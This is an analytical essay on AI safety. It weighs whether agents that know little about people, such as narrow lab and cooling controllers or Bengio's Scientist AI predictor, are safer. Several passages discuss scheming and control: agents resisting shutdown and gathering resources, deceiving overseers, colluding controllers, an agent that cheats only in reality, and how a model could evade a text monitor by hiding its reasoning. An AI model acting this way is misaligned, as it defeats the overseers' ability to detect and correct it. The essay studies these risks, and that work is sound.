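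Hubinger also pointed out that a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Its safety depends on not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about what they want from an AI. It was the only one of his eleven proposals with this drawback. A successful STEM AI could greatly improve the technology for building powerful AI without showing anyone how to make it safe. He suggested using it on problems that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, but wasn't sure this would work.

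Agents that have learned very little about people are already making it slightly cheaper to build AI systems that have learned a lot about them. AlphaChip laid out parts of the chips on which Google trains AI, and cooling controllers lower the cost of running data centres.

### Harm through ignorance

An agent that knows nothing about people can hurt them without any hostile aim. A laboratory agent rewarded for yield might vent a solvent into a corridor, because its score doesn't depend on the air there. With a reasonable model of people, it could predict that they would object. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that an explicit description of a task usually leaves out something people care about.

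The usual reply is that people can supply the missing limits themselves, as the building managers did for BCOOLER. They can also penalise side effects in general. The agent's score then becomes

*r* − λ*d*

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *d* is how far the surroundings have moved from their normal state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If venting the solvent gains 10 points of yield and shifts the corridor's air by 6 units, a λ of 2 turns the gain into a loss of 2 points. The agent keeps the solvent in without knowing that anybody breathes.

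The penalty works only if someone has put a sensor in the corridor. It also treats good and bad changes alike, so an agent would lose 12 points for cleaning the corridor's air by 6 units. Shah worried in 2019 that a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI that never did anything. He preferred methods that infer from the state of the world which changes people would mind, and those methods require a model of humans.

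For a plant with a dozen settings, a list of limits is good enough. Most industrial machinery has no model of the people around it, and engineers have long experience with guards, alarms and cut-off valves. The list becomes much harder to complete as the agent gains more ways to act. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves thought that agents operating directly in the real world would probably need to model people.

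### Too limited to matter

Shah's larger objection in 2019 was that an AI can't do what people want without information about what they want. Each bit of that information halves the range of things the AI might do, so twenty bits narrow a million possible behaviours to about one. Without that information, the system is worse at most jobs. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the older proposal on Arbital, wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a loss of ability for the sake of safety.

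But some valuable problems need very few of those bits. Hubinger mentioned protein folding and cures for major diseases, and thought AI for pure science might bring greater economic benefits than any other advanced AI. Shah agreed that AI could do superhuman scientific work without human models, at least sometimes, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Explaining how such a system would protect anyone from other AI was harder. Garrabrant suggested using it to invent reliable brain scanning, so people could eventually run trusted human minds on computers, but admitted that he didn't know how to get from one to the other.

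Interest in domain-limited AI has grown since then. In November 2025, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* set out a plan for very advanced systems that solve particular problems and tend to stay within one domain. Microsoft AI's chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in remarks reproduced by TelecomTalk that a series of domain-specific superintelligences would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold.

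An system working in a narrow domain may still need to model people. Suleyman's leading example is medical diagnosis, in which a system has to interpret patients' descriptions of their symptoms and doctors' notes. It would need a far better model of humans than a tokamak controller does. Because such a system can't be ignorant of people, the safety Suleyman expects must come from limits on what it does.

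Narrow systems also don't prevent someone else from building a general one. When a plant's owner installs a specialised controller instead of a general agent, one fewer general agent controls machinery. This helps, but how much depends on how many owners make the same choice, and they will mostly choose on price and performance.

### When the job grows

Owners may also start with a narrow agent and extend it. A company whose cooling controller works well might let it buy electricity, then book maintenance, then schedule laboratory runs for when electricity is cheap. Each addition brings new goals and conditions, and the world-model theorems give reason to expect that an agent that handles them all well has learned more about whatever affects them. Maintenance bookings depend on engineers' shifts and laboratory runs depend on what researchers want next, so the combined job could involve people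 all day even if each task involves little human contact.

The obvious defence is to isolate the agents and keep their tasks small. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest limiting an agent's knowledge to one field, its actions to that field's equipment, and its planning to a short horizon. One of their examples is an agent that operates a robotic apparatus for drug discovery. They think people might operate narrow agents safely if such limits make the risk of losing control small enough.

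The limits also raise operating costs. In the pre-cooling example, a controller that looks only 15 minutes ahead will never cool the building overnight, so its costs average 15 units a day. With a longer horizon, the daily cost is 10 units without the schedule and 5 with it. The short horizon removes most of the reason to model the staff, but it costs the owner an extra 5 to 10 units a day. An owner who notices that cost will be tempted to lengthen the horizon, and the change would not look like a decision to teach the controller about people.

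Separate agents also need a coordinator. In newer laboratories this is often a language model, which reintroduces an extensive model of humans where the important choices are made. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents might collude. For example, several controllers that share a power budget could learn to take turns exceeding it, and an engineer who inspected each one separately might find nothing wrong.

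### Aims that need no knowledge of people

Almost any lasting goal gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. This is as true of an agent whose goal is cold water or strong alloys as of one trained on novels. Hubinger thought that the best possible STEM AIs would probably have such subgoals and come into conflict with people. Christiano wrote in a comment that if an AI behaves well only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble one way or another.

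Garrabrant's side can reply, fairly persuasively, that a system may want to resist people without being able to. To deceive overseers until it is too late for them to react, a system needs some idea of what they will notice and believe. Without that, its first attempt is likely to be clumsy and easy to catch. Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat smarter than people. But he was more frightened of a vastly smarter STEM AI than of one trained under human oversight, because the STEM AI could want resources, study the world to get them, learn about people very quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

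Ignorance of humans therefore makes an agent safer for a time, and how long depends on whether the agent can keep learning. A tokamak network that stops changing after three days of training can't learn about its operators, but an agent of the type Silver and Sutton want, which learns from one stream of experience for years, has enough time to do so.

The reply is also weaker when oversight is simple. Langlois and Everitt found an agent that behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality, although it had no model of its supervisor's mind. It needed only some difference between the two situations and a reward for exploiting it. If a supervisor always checks in the same way, an agent can learn that pattern just as it learns the physics of a pump.

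An agent might also learn about minds without learning about humans. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that a system reasoning about agents in general could attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general scary too, though less so. This concern applies to Silver's plan to train agents among other agents in simulation, because the plan would keep human data out but give the agents many opponents and partners to learn about.

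### Systems that start from human text

In the debate, Garrabrant said that AI research without any safety community would have looked much like what he was proposing, since researchers had mostly just tried to solve problems. Shah thought people would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Shah was right that the industry would use human feedback. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the standard training for today's most powerful systems, which first learn to imitate vast amounts of human writing and are then rewarded for answers that users approve of. Further training on laboratory work is unlikely to remove what they learned from human writing.

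For the most capable systems, then, avoiding human models would mean starting again with a weaker method, and no leading developer shows any sign of doing so. Avoiding them still makes sense for plants that don't need a general system. A language model installed to do BCOOLER's job could write a persuasive note to a manager, which BCOOLER's own networks could not. The specialised network is therefore the safer purchase if the two save similar amounts of electricity.

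Part of Garrabrant's argument about detection may also hold, even for systems that know a lot about people. When a language model designs a protein, as in OpenAI's tests, knowing about people hardly helps, so a long stretch of reasoning about its reviewers would stand out, and a monitor could flag it for a person to read. The same monitor would be much less useful at Ginkgo, where GPT-5 had good reasons to think about what the staff could buy and fix. A model could defeat a monitor that only reads text by hiding its thoughts about people or by reasoning without writing them down, so detection would depend on the kind of internal inspection that Garrabrant hoped for.

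### Knowledge without a stake

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, would let an AI learn as much about people as it can but give it nothing to gain by using that knowledge against them. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues argue that a system can escape human control in the ways they fear only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. A system trained without human contact lacks one part of that intelligence, knowledge of people. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has no goals and very limited means to act, because it only estimates how probable statements are.

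*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a predictor on data that keep "a chemist wrote that this reaction works at pH 8" separate from "this reaction works at pH 8". The system has observed the first, but the second is a hypothesis whose probability it has to estimate from all the evidence. A predictor trained this way could, in principle, attribute three years of student experiments at pH 8 to the students' habits and remain unsure about other pH values. Its model of humans would help it correct for people's biases, which a system that knew nothing about chemists could not do.

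They also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A laboratory advisor trained this way would not be rewarded for persuasive wording, because training would score only how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data.

The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

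*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The predictors that training might start from can be sorted into groups with about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but they only argue that the two factors are small. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. If a plan depends on 20 such errors and each happens independently one time in ten, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. But errors in a single network are often related. If one misunderstanding about a toxic gas affected all 20 answers, the chance of all 20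 errors could be close to one in ten. They leave out isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

BCOOLER already had roughly this structure. Its networks only made predictions, while ordinary code chose the actions and enforced the limits. The whole system was still an agent, which is what most customers want. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that he was extending the design to agents. One could use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. He expects similar guarantees to hold, but the July proof does not cover this extension.

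*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that even a pure predictor could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an agent. LawZero's response is a guardrail. The predictor estimates the harm an answer could cause, and the surrounding software withholds the answer if the estimate is too high, so the protection depends on the estimate being accurate.

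The post also argues that observation alone can't show what causes what, and that a system barred from acting will fall behind one that experiments. BCOOLER's engineers had evidence for this, since their networks couldn't learn the effect of the condenser pumps from records of operation under fixed rules. But Bengio's predictor can propose experiments for others to run, and the results can be added to the data for its next round of training. That would suit a laboratory that works in batches, like Ginkgo's, better than a controller that has to adjust while it runs.

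The post's last objection, which is closest to Garrabrant's, is that a model trained on human text may learn to play human characters, some of them malicious. Separating claims from facts is supposed to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues have so far specified only what this step must achieve and do not yet have a finished method. They write that experiments will have to test whether the distinction carries over to subjects where nearly all the data are people's claims.

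Wiblin also reports that some critics think the approach may arrive too late to matter. Bengio responds that, with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then and would need billions to train a model from scratch at the scale of the leading ones. Silver's company, whose agents would learn by pursuing goals, raised about thirty times as much in its first round.
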